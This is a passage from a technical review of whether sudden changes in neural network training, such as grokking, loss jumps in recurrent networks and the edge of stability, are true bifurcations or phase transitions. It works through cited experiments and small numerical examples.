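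- **An unoccupied middle.** With a = 3, no attractor ever lies between −1 and 1, so nobody stays there.
- **Hysteresis.** As b rises, the jump up comes at 2. As b falls again, the jump down comes only at −2.
- **Slow recovery.** Disturbances die away more and more slowly as b approaches the value at which the attractor vanishes.

The other four of the eight "flags" are the sudden jump itself, unusually large variance, unusually strong responses to disturbances, and nearly identical starting points leading to different outcomes.

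Van der Maas and Molenaar consider some flags stronger evidence than others. They concede that accelerating growth can also produce a sudden jump and two peaks, but they consider hysteresis and unusual variance unique to catastrophe models. The claim about variance seems too strong. If every child follows the same S-shaped curve but starts at a different time, scores on a given day vary most when about half the children have made the change.

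Van der Maas and Molenaar's own data show that a jump proves little by itself. Over seven months, 101 pupils took a computer version of the liquid test in 11 sessions, and 24 improved sharply. The researchers aligned those 24 records at the moment of improvement and fitted a model with a step and a straight-line trend. The model explained 88 percent of the variation, nearly all of it through the step. But selecting pupils who improved sharply and aligning their records this way favors a step, and with sessions about three weeks apart, a change that took two weeks would look instantaneous.

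Researchers soon tried the tests on neural networks using the balance-scale task, in which a child or network predicts which side will go down. Children at first compare only the weights, and later also consider distance when the weights are equal. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, replicated a well-known network for this task and found no evidence of stage transitions. Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, later presented a network that showed the flags seen in children's data, although they call the transition continuous in their title. The flags are therefore weaker evidence of a bifurcation than the original proposal suggests.

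In work on modern networks, Zhao and colleagues found that outcomes in language models had a two-peaked distribution. Ersoy and Wiesner prepared coexisting states in deep linear networks by lowering the weight decay. Wang and colleagues compared responses to small disturbances before and during grokking. None of these studies measured all four signs in the same network.

Psychologists rely on flags because they rarely know the equations that govern a child's behavior. Hartelman and Molenaar distinguish detection by flags from analysis of a process whose equations are known. Researchers know a neural network's update rule exactly, so they need flags only when direct analysis is too difficult.

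### A critical weight decay near 0.016

In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained a four-layer transformer on half the pairs for addition modulo 97, with 210 runs across 13 values of weight decay. Almost no runs grokked at the lowest values, nearly all did between 0.1 and 2.0, and at 10 the attention heads collapsed into identical patterns. An S-shaped curve fitted to the share of runs that grokked put the lower boundary at 0.0158, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200.

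This number belongs to one experimental setup. When Verma pooled four arithmetic operations, the estimate for the same small transformer was 0.0077. It was 0.0365 for a recurrent network and 0.0511 for a network without attention. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), runs on addition modulo 31 grokked at 0.0001, more than 150 times below Verma's value, and at 0.01 they no longer fitted the training set. (Optimizers can apply weight decay in different ways, which may account for part of the gap.)

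A more serious problem is that the boundary may depend on how long training runs. Suppose one weight has no effect on the training examples, its correct value on unseen examples is zero, and it starts at 1. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks it as e^(−λt), so its squared error falls to 1 percent of its initial value at t = 2.3/λ. If training stops at t = 10,000, the network seems to generalize only when λ is above 0.00023. If training stops at t = 100,000, the apparent threshold is ten times lower. Neither threshold is a bifurcation, because zero is the weight's only attractor for every positive λ.

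*To Grok Grokking* (2026) studies ridge regression, which fits a linear model with weight decay of strength λ, and finds that the delay before generalization grows as 1/λ. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, runs with λ below some threshold won't have generalized yet. This threshold can't be a bifurcation, because ridge regression has a single attractor for any positive λ.

Verma derives a similar formula for transformers in an appendix. If grokking requires the weights to complete 99 percent of their shrinkage before training ends, the critical weight decay is

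λ = 4.6/(ηκT),

where η is the step size, T the length of training and κ a factor that describes how fast the optimizer actually shrinks the weights. With η = 0.001, T = 20,000 and κ = 18.6, this gives 0.0124, which is inside the measured interval. The agreement is partly a matter of choice. Verma fitted κ to one run, two of five random seeds gave thresholds outside the interval, and requiring 95 percent of the shrinkage instead of 99 would give 0.0081. But whatever the exact constants, the formula implies that training twice as long halves the threshold, so there would be no critical value above zero for unlimited training.

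The time before grokking doesn't show whether grokking is a bifurcation either. It fell from 1,090 epochs at a weight decay of 0.1 to 83 epochs at 2.0. Verma fits these times with a power law that diverges at a weight decay of 0.0158, which would resemble the slowing near a critical point. But a power law that diverges only at zero weight decay, with an exponent of about −0.86, passes through the same two times.

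*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports another sweep on addition modulo 97, with ten seeds at each value:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | none |

In the paper's theory, the delay is proportional to 1/λ, which would put grokking at λ = 0.01 near step 127,000. The runs at 0.01 also look unfinished, because a measure of their total weight had fallen only from about 14,700 to 11,900, whereas it fell to about 1,900 in the runs at 0.1.

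The upper edge is a better candidate for a bifurcation. In the three-layer linear model that Ersoy and Wiesner studied, the learned state disappears when the weight penalty is too strong, and longer training cannot recover it. Real networks also fail under heavy decay. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) swept weight decay in a network of about 12,000 weights that learned addition modulo 10. The share of runs that grokked was 20 percent without weight decay, 27 percent at 0.01, 90 percent at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. The three late successes at λ = 2.0 in the table above might be expected near such an edge, where a run may linger or depend on a chance escape. Three runs are too few to tell which of these happened.

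A run's state may also change after a sweep records it. When Verma extended 20 runs to 20,000 epochs, four failed to retain what they had learned, and accuracy on unseen pairs in one run fell to 46 percent. A sweep that stopped training soon after grokking would have counted that run as a success.

### Critical dataset size and ungrokking

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose a theory in which the amount of training data is the control parameter. They call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits with small weights. A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it has to store every new example, while a general circuit, which has learned the rule, doesn't need to change. At some *critical dataset size* the two are equally efficient, and above it weight decay favors the general circuit.

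They tested the premise on networks that contained only one of the circuits. They trained on random labels to get networks that only memorized. For networks that only generalized, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95 percent of the logits' size came from the periodic components. As the dataset grew, memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits, but generalizing networks did not.

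The theory also predicts *ungrokking*, in which a network that has grokked returns to memorization when it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all the pairs modulo 113, then continued on subsets of various sizes. As the subsets got smaller, final accuracy on unseen pairs fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero within a narrow range of sizes. As predicted, the drop occurred at almost the same size for every weight decay they tried, because weight decay affects how fast one circuit replaces the other but not which is more efficient.

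This confirmed an unusual prediction, which few explanations of grokking have done. But it does not show that an attractor vanished. In the theory, a circuit's weights must have a norm of w^(1/κ)P to contribute w to the logits, where κ plays the part of the number of layers and P measures inefficiency. Let the two circuits together supply a fixed output of 1 on training examples, with a share g from the generalizing circuit, and suppose their squared norms add. The weight penalty is then proportional to

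g^(2/κ) + R(1 − g)^(2/κ),

where R is the squared inefficiency of memorizing divided by that of generalizing. R increases with the size of the dataset. On unseen pairs memorization favors a wrong answer, so the network is right when g is above one half.

| R | One layer: only attractor | One layer: unseen pairs | Three layers: attractors | Three layers: lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | g = 0.33 | wrong | g = 0 and g = 1 | g = 0 |
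| 0.9 | g = 0.47 | wrong | g = 0 and g = 1 | g = 0 |
| 1.1 | g = 0.52 | right | g = 0 and g = 1 | g = 1 |
| 2.0 | g = 0.67 | right | g = 0 and g = 1 | g = 1 |

With one layer, the attractor moves smoothly as the dataset grows, and accuracy jumps from 0 to 100 percent as g passes one half. This jump is a threshold crossing along a control parameter instead of time. A steep readout can therefore make smooth change look abrupt in a sweep of accuracy, just as it can in a training curve. With three layers, both pure states are attractors at every dataset size, so a network stays in whichever one it is in unless something pushes it out.

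Varma and colleagues' theory allows either a mixture or a single winner, so they looked for mixtures in practice. They trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six of the 200 runs ended with intermediate accuracy on unseen pairs, one of them at 83 percent. They call this *semi-grokking*. It is evidence against a gap at intermediate accuracy, and so favors something like the one-layer column. However, many other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokked runs would also have changed with longer training.

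According to an appendix, grokked networks lost their solution only at around 800 to 1,000 examples, whereas networks trained from scratch semi-grokked at around 2,000. Between those sizes, a network's state seems to depend on its history, as it would with two attractors. This is the closest these experiments come to showing hysteresis. Varma and colleagues call the idea of one critical size oversimplified.

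The gap has other possible explanations. The time needed to grok rises steeply as the dataset shrinks, so new networks trained on 1,200 examples may not have finished grokking. The grokked networks had also learned from every pair, and they may have found an unusually efficient circuit, since efficiency varied considerably between seeds.

A better test would change the dataset size in small steps, down and then up again, with the same network. If there is one attractor that moves at speed v, and the state approaches it at rate k, the state lags behind by about v/k. The downward and upward paths therefore differ, which looks like hysteresis, but halving the sweep speed halves the gap between them. With true hysteresis, a gap remains however slow the sweep is.

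The theory relies on weight decay, but networks sometimes grok without it, as 20 percent of the modulo 10 runs did. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits. This would extend the theory, but it is harder to test.

### Does the boundary sharpen in larger problems?

A small system can have a steep but smooth response where a large one has a true break. Physicists distinguish these responses with *finite-size scaling*, which compares systems of different sizes. If the steepness levels off as the system grows, the change is a smooth *crossover*. If the response keeps getting steeper, there is probably a phase transition in the limit of infinite size.

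Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this method to modular arithmetic. They measured size by the prime p in addition modulo p, so increasing p enlarges the task while the network stays the same. They used 13 primes from 53 to 251, ten training fractions from 15 to 80 percent of the pairs, and 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,500 addition runs. Each run trained a two-layer transformer with a weight decay of 1 for at most 40,000 steps.

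They did not use accuracy as the order parameter, since it depends on the readout. Instead they recorded the hidden activity on unseen pairs, found the directions in which it varied most and computed

m = ln(variance in the top five directions / variance in all the others).

The measure m is 0 if the top five directions hold half the variance, 2.2 if they hold 90 percent and 4.6 if they hold 99 percent. A high m indicates that the network has concentrated its activity in a few directions, as a network with a periodic solution does. Each run's m is an average over its last 40 recorded checkpoints, or about 1,000 steps. As the prime grew, the change from low to high m became steeper and settled near the same training fraction.

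To locate the boundary, they used a version of the *Binder ratio*, a statistic of how a quantity varies between runs:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets are averages over the 50 seeds. If every seed gives the same m, U is 0.67. If half the seeds have m near zero and the others share one higher value, U is 0.33. Near a phase transition, the theory writes m as a power of the system's size multiplied by a function of the distance from the critical point, with that distance also rescaled by size. The power cancels in U. At the critical point itself the distance is zero, so U is the same for every size, and curves of U for different sizes should cross there.

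The curves for addition crossed near a training fraction of 0.39. A follow-up used six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions between 0.36 and 0.46, again with 50 seeds each. The curves then crossed at about 0.418, and the spread of the crossings narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019. The crossings did not drift significantly with size in either experiment. Such curves can cross in several places, and Bi and colleagues kept only the main group of crossings, so the narrow spread is somewhat less impressive than it looks. The curves for subtraction and multiplication also crossed, at 0.465 and 0.431.

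They then asked whether the differences between seeds keep growing with the prime. For each prime, they took the largest variance of m across seeds, multiplied by the number of seeds. To these values they fitted a power law, which grows without limit, and a curve proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. They compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for a better fit and adds a penalty for each free parameter. The power law's AIC was lower by 11.4 in the first experiment and by 16.8 in the second. If each prime supplied one data point, the power law's squared errors were about 2.4 times smaller in the first experiment and 16 times smaller in the second.

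This is strong evidence against that smooth alternative. But 1 − e^(−bp) grows at most in proportion to p, so any faster growth over the tested range would be evidence against it, even if the peaks leveled off at larger primes. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one simple crossover curve.

They could not determine the type of transition. In a *first-order* transition, two separate states coexist, and which one is favored switches. In a *continuous* transition, the order parameter grows from its old value without a jump. In the first experiment, the lowest values of U extrapolated to about zero for infinitely large primes, which suggests a continuous transition. In the second, U became negative at the two largest primes and extrapolated to −0.67, which physicists often take as a sign of a first-order transition. Yet the distribution of final values of m had a single peak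 under every condition they examined.

U can be negative even if the runs don't form two groups. For example, U would be −1 if m followed an exponential distribution, which has one peak and a long tail. However, one of their tests for two peaks required the groups to be of similar size. If a tenth of the runs had a high m and the rest were near zero, U would be −2.3, and that test could miss the smaller group.

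### What "final" means after 40,000 steps

Bi and colleagues analyze how final states change across training fractions. Their analysis does not directly cover the jump in time within a single run, which happens at a fixed fraction. A network trained on 60 percent of the pairs stays at that fraction while it groks, so it never crosses the boundary near 40 percent.

The states also may not have been final. Nanda and colleagues' transformer grokked modulo 113 with 30 percent of the pairs, and the semi-grokking runs used at most 16 percent. The networks differ, but a transformer can clearly learn modular addition from less data than a boundary near 40 percent implies. Bi and colleagues also mapped training fraction against weight decay for modulo 113, and the edge of the grokking region moved with weight decay. In Varma and colleagues' theory, weight decay affects the time needed to grok but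 not the critical dataset size, so a limit on training time would produce such a shift.

The time limit also affected each size differently. With 512 pairs per step and a training fraction of 0.4, a 40,000-step run uses each training pair about 18,000 times for p = 53, but only about 325 times for p = 397. If the time to grok varies between seeds, the variance across seeds will be greatest where about half the runs have grokked before the limit. Repeating the follow-up with 400,000 steps would show whether the crossings stay near 0.42 or move to smaller fractions. So far, the results show that the boundary sharpens as the task gets larger under one training protocol, which is more than earlier comparisons with phase transitions had shown.

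### A first-order theory without time

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, study networks at equilibrium, so their results don't depend on a limit on training time. They add random noise to gradient descent with weight decay and train until the distribution of the weights stops changing. This distribution is a Bayesian *posterior*, which gives each setting of the weights a probability based on the data and a prior preference for small weights. The control parameters are the number of examples, the amount of noise and the width of the network.

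In the main example, the correct output depends on the input along a single direction, through a linear term and a smaller cubic term. The order parameter Φ is the overlap between one neuron's input weights and that direction. The probability of Φ is proportional to e^(−dS(Φ)), where d is the number of inputs, so a higher S makes a state less probable. Because d multiplies S, small differences in S change the probability greatly. With 150 inputs, a state whose S is 0.01 above the minimum is 22 percent as probable as the state at the minimum, and one whose S is 0.1 above it is about 0.00003 percent as probable.

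The theory describes three stages as the amount of data grows or the noise falls:

1. S has its lowest point at Φ = 0, and every neuron fluctuates around it. The neurons adapt to the task gradually, and the network learns mostly the linear part.
2. Two other low points, near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1, become as deep as the one at zero. Some neurons move there and specialize in the task.
3. The specialized states become the only probable ones, and all the neurons move to them.

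The second stage lasts for a range of settings because neurons that specialize reduce the network's error, which weakens the pull on the others to specialize. The low points therefore stay equally deep while more neurons move over. Rubin and colleagues compare this to droplets forming in compressed vapor, where each new droplet relieves some of the pressure that would create the next.

They checked the predictions with an ensemble of 200 trained networks. The smallest had 700 neurons and 150 inputs and was trained on 3,000 examples. As the networks got larger, the cubic part appeared more abruptly, at a noise level of about 0.18. For modular addition, they solved the theory's equations numerically. The mixed stage began at a noise level of about 0.227 and ended near 0.175, and the network's error fell by 30 percent during that stage.

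The single peaks that Bi and colleagues found could occur even at a first-order transition if there is a mixed stage. In this theory, specialized and unspecialized neurons coexist within each network, rather than in separate networks. Networks with many neurons would all have roughly the same share of specialized ones, so their outcomes could form a single peak. Looking for two peaks among the neurons would test the theory more directly.

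The theory is less informative about the delay in grokking. Its modular addition network trains on every pair, so there are no unseen pairs to test for late generalization. The approximation behind the main results also removes the gap between training and test performance, though an appendix shows that the same features form with finite datasets, where the gap exists. At equilibrium, the network's state doesn't depend on its history, so there can be no hysteresis or waiting time.

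An equilibrium transition also differs from a bifurcation. A first-order transition occurs when two minima are equally deep, and both may exist well before and after it. In Ersoy and Wiesner's model, an equilibrium theory would place the transition at the weight penalty where the learned and unlearned states have equal loss, at least for weak noise. The bifurcation occurs at a stronger penalty, where the learned state disappears.

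### Transitions of the posterior and of the training path

*Singular learning theory*, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same outputs, draws a related distinction. It asks which region of weight space the posterior favors as the number of examples n grows. The cost of a region is approximately

nL + C ln n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region and C measures the complexity of the solutions there. (The Local Learning Coefficient mentioned earlier is an estimate of C.) With few examples, complexity matters more. With many, the loss does.

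Suppose a simple region has L = 0.1 and C = 5, and a complex one has L = 0 and C = 25. Their posterior probabilities are equal at about 1,457 examples. At 1,300 examples the simple region is about 660,000 times more probable, and at 1,600 the complex region is about 250,000 times more probable. This switch is a *Bayesian transition*, with the number of examples as its control parameter. The average loss at each setting of the weights is the same at 1,300 and 1,600 examples, so neither region has appeared or vanished.

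In a *dynamical transition*, training moves the network from one region to another while the dataset stays fixed. Researchers who use singular learning theory hope that the two kinds of transition often involve the same regions, so that training moves from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss. If so, estimating C at successive checkpoints could reveal stages of training that are not visible in the loss curve.

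But the loss can follow an S-shaped drop during training without a matching change in the posterior. In the model with two factors a and b, the loss near the origin is about 0.5 for every example, so the posterior has little mass there after a few dozen examples at most. Gradient descent still plateaus near the origin with the exact average gradient, which corresponds to unlimited data, because each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor and both are small.

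Interacting components are therefore a simpler explanation for many S-curves, and Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments directly support this explanation for induction heads. The posterior may still explain which solution more data will favor, but it depends only on the data, the model and the prior, so it stays the same when a and b start closer to zero, even though the drop comes later.

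## Bifurcations located directly in networks

In a sweep, researchers infer a bifurcation from where training runs end up. For some networks, they can instead compute the resting points and check how many exist and which attract at each setting of the weights. Most of these networks are *recurrent*, meaning they feed their activity back into themselves, so the running network can bifurcate as its weights change.

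*A ghost mechanism* (2025), which models abrupt learning in recurrent networks, also uses "bifurcation" for changes in the number or stability of periodic orbits and other invariant sets (sets of states that the dynamics never leave). This matters because a recurrent network may repeat a cycle of states forever.

### A neuron that remembers a sign

The one-unit network described earlier gains two attractors as its feedback weight w passes 1. If x is the neuron's activity, a continuous-time version with the same attractors is

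dx/dt = −x + tanh(wx).

Near zero, dx/dt is about (w − 1)x, so at w = 1 the resting point at zero stops attracting and the two new attractors branch off from it in a *pitchfork bifurcation*.

Suppose the neuron has to remember a sign. Its state x starts slightly above or below zero, and a long time later x should be 1 if it started above and −1 if it started below.

| Weight w | Attractors | Squared error after a long wait |
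|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 0.17 and −0.17 | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 and −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 and −0.86 | 0.02 |

The error stays constant as w rises from 0.5 to 1, then falls by three quarters between 1 and 1.1. This drop comes from a true bifurcation of the running neuron, even if w rises at a constant rate.

There is no hysteresis, because lowering w below 1 brings x back to zero. Hysteresis appears if the neuron also receives a constant input b, so that dx/dt = −x + tanh(wx + b). With w = 2 and b = 0 there are two attractors. Raising b past 0.533 removes the lower one in a saddle-node bifurcation, and x jumps from about −0.71 to 0.99. It returns to negative values only when b falls below −0.533. Because a pitchfork bifurcation can lack hysteresis, a sweep that finds none does not rule out a bifurcation.

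This second example also shows how a bifurcation can obstruct training. At w = 2, no value of b gives an attractor between −0.71 and 0.71, so training that adjusts only b cannot make the neuron settle at 0.3.

### Training runs that cross a bifurcation

*Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to Kenji Doya, who pointed out in 1992 that training can cross a saddle-node bifurcation even in a one-unit network. The paper studies recurrent networks of ReLU units and proves that some bifurcations directly affect the loss gradient.

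A one-unit version of their network follows

zₜ = a·zₜ₋₁ + w·max(zₜ₋₁, 0) + h.

While z is positive, each step multiplies it by s = a + w and adds h. If h = 1, the resting point is 1/(1 − s), which is 10 at s = 0.9 and 100 at s = 0.99. It tends to infinity as s approaches 1, and beyond that the activity grows without limit. The resting point's sensitivity to w is 1/(1 − s)², which rises from 100 to 10,000 between those two values of s. The first theorem proves that the loss gradient tends to infinity at every bifurcation of this kind, from any start in the attractor's basin. With a finite sequence, the gradient is very large but finite. For example, after 100 steps from z = 0, z's sensitivity to w at s = 1 is 4,950.

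The second theorem concerns *border collisions*, in which an attractor reaches the border where a ReLU unit switches on or off, and then disappears or changes its behavior. According to the theorem, the gradients for all the parameters shrink to zero at such a collision. In the one-unit network, the gradients for a and w do shrink to zero, because the resting point h/(1 − s) reaches the border at z = 0. The gradient for h does not, so the theorem seems to need a restriction.

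To find bifurcations in larger networks, Eisenmann and colleagues used the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay switched on. If the units switched on in each state of a cycle are known, finding the cycle only requires solving linear equations. But 20 hidden units can be on or off in about a million combinations, and each state may have a different one. Their search program picks a combination for each state, solves the equations and checks whether the solution switches on the same units. If it doesn't, the program tries again with the combinations found in the solution. A bifurcation has occurred between two checkpoints if a cycle has appeared, disappeared or changed stability.

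A network with 272 parameters was trained to reproduce the voltage of a rodent's brain cell, which fires in spikes. The well-trained network had a stable cycle of 39 states that corresponded to spiking. The loss curve had several steep jumps, and at one of them the program located a bifurcation of the kind in the first theorem. There, the network's activity diverged toward minus infinity and it lost the spiking behavior it had learned. This is among the most direct evidence that such jumps can be bifurcations, although in this case the network's performance suddenly got worse rather than better.

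A change to the training method supports the causal link. At each step, *generalized teacher forcing* mixes the network's state with a state inferred from the data, giving the inferred state a weight of α. If the network's weights can stretch a state by at most a factor r, the mixture stretches it by at most (1 − α)r, which is below 1 when α is above 1 − 1/r. For r = 1.25, any α above 0.2 prevents the runaway bifurcation. In an example with ten units, an α of 0.1 turned a loss curve with several sharp jumps into a smooth one. The guarantee covers only the forced system used in training, and the same weights may behave differently when the network runs freely.

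### Why the loss can drop at a bifurcation

Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, studied cases in which a bifurcation helps. They used a standard technique that reduces a large system near a bifurcation to the one or two directions in which its stability changes. For a pitchfork, the state x in that direction follows

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + μ)xₜ − xₜ³,

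where μ is a combination of the weights that reaches zero at the bifurcation.

While x is small, xₜ is about (1 + μ)ᵗx₀, and its sensitivity to μ is t(1 + μ)ᵗ⁻¹x₀. After 100 steps, this sensitivity is 100x₀ at the bifurcation (μ = 0) but about 0.003x₀ at μ = −0.1, so the same small change in the weights has more than 30,000 times the effect at the bifurcation. Gradient descent can therefore make little progress while μ is well below zero and then move quickly once μ gets close to zero.

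The fast learning happens in only one direction, which can hurt other parts of a task. Let aₘ measure how well subtask m's error lines up with that direction, and let a be the sum of aₘ over all subtasks. Each subtask's loss changes at a rate proportional to −aₘ·a. If two subtasks have aₘ = 3 and −1, then a = 2 and the products −aₘ·a are −6 and 2, so the first loss falls three times as fast as the second rises.

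Hazelden and Shea-Brown observed this in a network that had to settle at one of two fixed points from some starting states and follow a periodic orbit from others. Near step 8,800, the first fixed-point bifurcations coincided with a sudden drop in the fixed-point loss, while the orbit loss rose and then stayed high for much longer. The formula predicted the sign and approximate size of most of the main loss changes, but it made a few large errors where other directions also mattered.

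They tested the reduction more strictly by building each of five types of bifurcation into networks of 32 tanh units with 1,056 parameters. At the points closest to the bifurcation, the predicted sensitivities were within 0.7 to 8.4 percent of the measured ones, without being fitted to them.

The sensitivity alone can't detect a bifurcation. Hazelden and Shea-Brown caution that slow dynamics without a classical bifurcation can produce a similar peak, and that not every jump in the loss is a bifurcation. To locate a bifurcation, they followed the fixed points as a parameter changed and looked for a change in stability.

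An input can also be the control parameter. Researchers kept the weights of a network trained on 15 tasks fixed and varied one input signal from 0 to 1. For one memory task, this changed the activity from a single attractor to a ring of nearly stationary states that can store the direction of a stimulus.

### Oscillation at the edge of stability

Training can bifurcate even when the network is not recurrent, because gradient descent moves in separate steps. Near a minimum with curvature λ, each step multiplies the weights' displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 19, the multiplier is −0.9, so the weights bounce from side to side and settle. At λ = 21 it is −1.1, and the bounces grow. When curvature differs by direction, the minimum stops attracting the weights once η times the largest curvature, called the *sharpness*, passes 2.

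The weights need not diverge after that. If the gradient is λ·tanh(x) instead of λx, it levels off away from the minimum, and at ηλ = 2.1, x settles into alternating between 0.39 and −0.39. This is a *flip bifurcation*, in which a fixed point gives way to an oscillation that repeats every two steps.

Flip bifurcations are common in deep learning. The sharpness often rises during training until it reaches 2/η, then hovers around that value, a regime called the *edge of stability*. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. A plot of smoothed loss may show nothing unusual at the point where the minimum loses stability.

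Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, explains why training can continue. Large networks have curves or surfaces of minima, and oscillation across such a surface pushes the weights along it toward lower sharpness. The earlier two-factor model with loss ½(ab − 1)² shows this exactly. Its minima lie on the curve ab = 1, where the sharpness is a² + b². Each step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so moderate oscillations make a and b more equal in size and the nearby minimum less sharp. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the oscillation can die out.

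Gan proves convergence when η is exactly 2 divided by the sharpness of a nearby minimum. The theorem requires the following:

- A single steepest direction, with the surface of minima accounting for every flat direction.
- A condition on higher derivatives that makes the two-step oscillation stable.
- A sharpness that varies along the surface.

The theorem applies only when training starts close to a minimum, so it explains how the oscillation can be harmless but is little help in understanding a long plateau far from any minimum. It also doesn't explain why sharpness rises.

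### Delayed passage

A system can also pass a critical value and respond only much later. Suppose w in the first one-neuron example starts at 0.9 and rises by 0.001 per unit of time, with x starting at 0.01. x shrinks until w reaches 1, when x is about 0.00007. Zero is now unstable, but x has to grow from this tiny value and does not get back to 0.01 until w reaches 1.1. By then the positive attractor is at 0.50. Someone who watched only x would date the change well after the bifurcation.

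The delay depends on where the sweep began, because growth after the critical value has to make up for the shrinkage before it. If the sweep starts at w = 0.8, x doesn't return to its starting size until w = 1.2. Halving the sweep speed doesn't bring this point closer to 1, because x has longer to shrink as well as longer to grow. Even a very slow sweep can therefore make a bifurcation appear at the wrong value, unless the experimenter disturbs the system or lets it settle at each value.

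The mathematician Anatoly Neishtadt worked out the general theory of this *delayed passage*. Itin tested it in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), using a network that classifies pictures of clothing. Itin adjusted the step size so that R, the ratio of sharpness to its critical value, rose steadily through 1. A second copy of the network started a tiny distance away in the steepest direction, and Itin recorded when the distance between the copies, after shrinking, returned to its initial size.

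| R at the start of the sweep | R at the return, measured | R at the return, slow-sweep theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.115 | 1.118 |
| 0.9 | 1.020 | 1.029 |

The distance shrank by up to eight orders of magnitude before it grew back. A linear model driven by the measured sharpness, with no fitted coefficients, predicted the exact step at which the distance returned in all 81 sweeps that Itin analyzed.

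Noise shortens the delay by keeping the disturbance from shrinking too far. With a moderate amount of added gradient noise, the distance returned at R between 1.05 and 1.06 for all sweep starting points from 0.1 to 0.5. Ordinary training on random batches may therefore have much shorter delays than training on the full dataset.

The agreement is very good, but Itin imposed the sweep and used a network that was already well trained. In ordinary training of a larger image network, faster rises in sharpness were associated with larger overshoots of the threshold, but the overshoots were bigger than the theory predicted, and Itin could not identify what determined their size.

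### A pitchfork outside the network

Yang's *Feature Lottery?* applies the idea of a delayed response to how concepts form. Yang gave each network a *probe*, a separate model that fits K round clouds of points to the network's hidden activity. All the clouds have the same precision β, which is 1 divided by their variance. The probe learns alongside the network but sends no gradient back, so it doesn't affect the network's training.

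Suppose the centers of all the clouds coincide at the average activity. If the clouds are wider than the data, separating them doesn't improve the description. If they are narrower than the data in its widest direction, it does. The coinciding centers therefore lose their stability at

β_c = 1/(largest variance of the hidden activity).

If the largest variance is 4, for example, the centers split in a pitchfork bifurcation when β passes 0.25. Yang uses the ratio β/β_c to measure when structure in the activity first becomes available.

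The bifurcation in the probe is real. On artificial data, the computed loss of stability matched the formula to four decimals. As β rose, the centers visibly separated only when it was about 30 percent above the critical value, but as β fell, they merged within 4 percent of that value. Yang attributes this gap to the time the centers need to move apart from tiny initial differences, rather than to hysteresis.

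In a case closer to concept formation, Yang trained a *sparse autoencoder*, which re-expresses a network's activity as a small number of active features, on the activity of a fixed language model. Yang scored how consistently each of the autoencoder's 2,048 features responded to one part of speech, such as nouns. At step 46 of 20,000, the features' scores had a rank correlation of 0.03 with their final scores. The correlation was 0.16 at the onset of structure, around step 261, then 0.41 at step 1,000 and 0.88 at step 10,000. The features began to take on lasting roles near the onset, but mostly settled into them later. This result is consistent with a bifurcation whose effects unfold gradually, although the same correlations could arise without one.

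### Modular addition

The results on recurrent networks do not apply directly to grokking, because a transformer that adds two numbers in one pass has no long-run activity. Eisenmann and colleagues suggest that similar effects may occur in very deep networks, where many layers act somewhat like time steps, but the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues has only one layer. Training can still bifurcate, as it does at the edge of stability, so the question is whether such a bifurcation is related to the late rise in accuracy.

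Yang's experiment seems to connect the two. It trained one-layer transformers on their full training set at every step, with three random seeds per setting. The training set contained 30 percent of all pairs, except in one row.

| Setting | β passes β_c (step) | Training pairs memorized (step) | Grokking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 97, weight decay 1 | 37 | 253 | 8,900 |
| Modulo 113, weight decay 1 | 39 | 297 | 6,633 |
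| Modulo 97, weight decay 0.3 | 36 | 263 | 38,150 |
| Modulo 97, weight decay 1, 50 percent of pairs | 54 | 242 | 1,250 |
| Modulo 97, no weight decay | 36 | 273 | not within 50,000 |

On Yang's account, the network becomes able to generalize within about the first 40 steps, and the rest of the wait for grokking is the slow drift described earlier. But the crossing comes even before memorization, and its timing barely helps predict when grokking will happen. The networks without weight decay crossed as early as the others but never grokked. They also had the highest final ratio, more than 400, compared with averages of about 60 to 130 in the settings that grokked. If the ratio helps predict anything here, it does so only when combined with the weight decay, which the experimenter already knows.

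The timing of the crossing also depends on how Yang set up the probe. Its precision started at 0.082, chosen to be below β_c, and rose as the probe learned. With the same starting value, the ratio of precision to β_c was already about 13 for the hidden activity of the language model Pythia, so no crossing could occur. A different starting precision could move or remove the crossing in the grokking runs without changing the transformer's weights.

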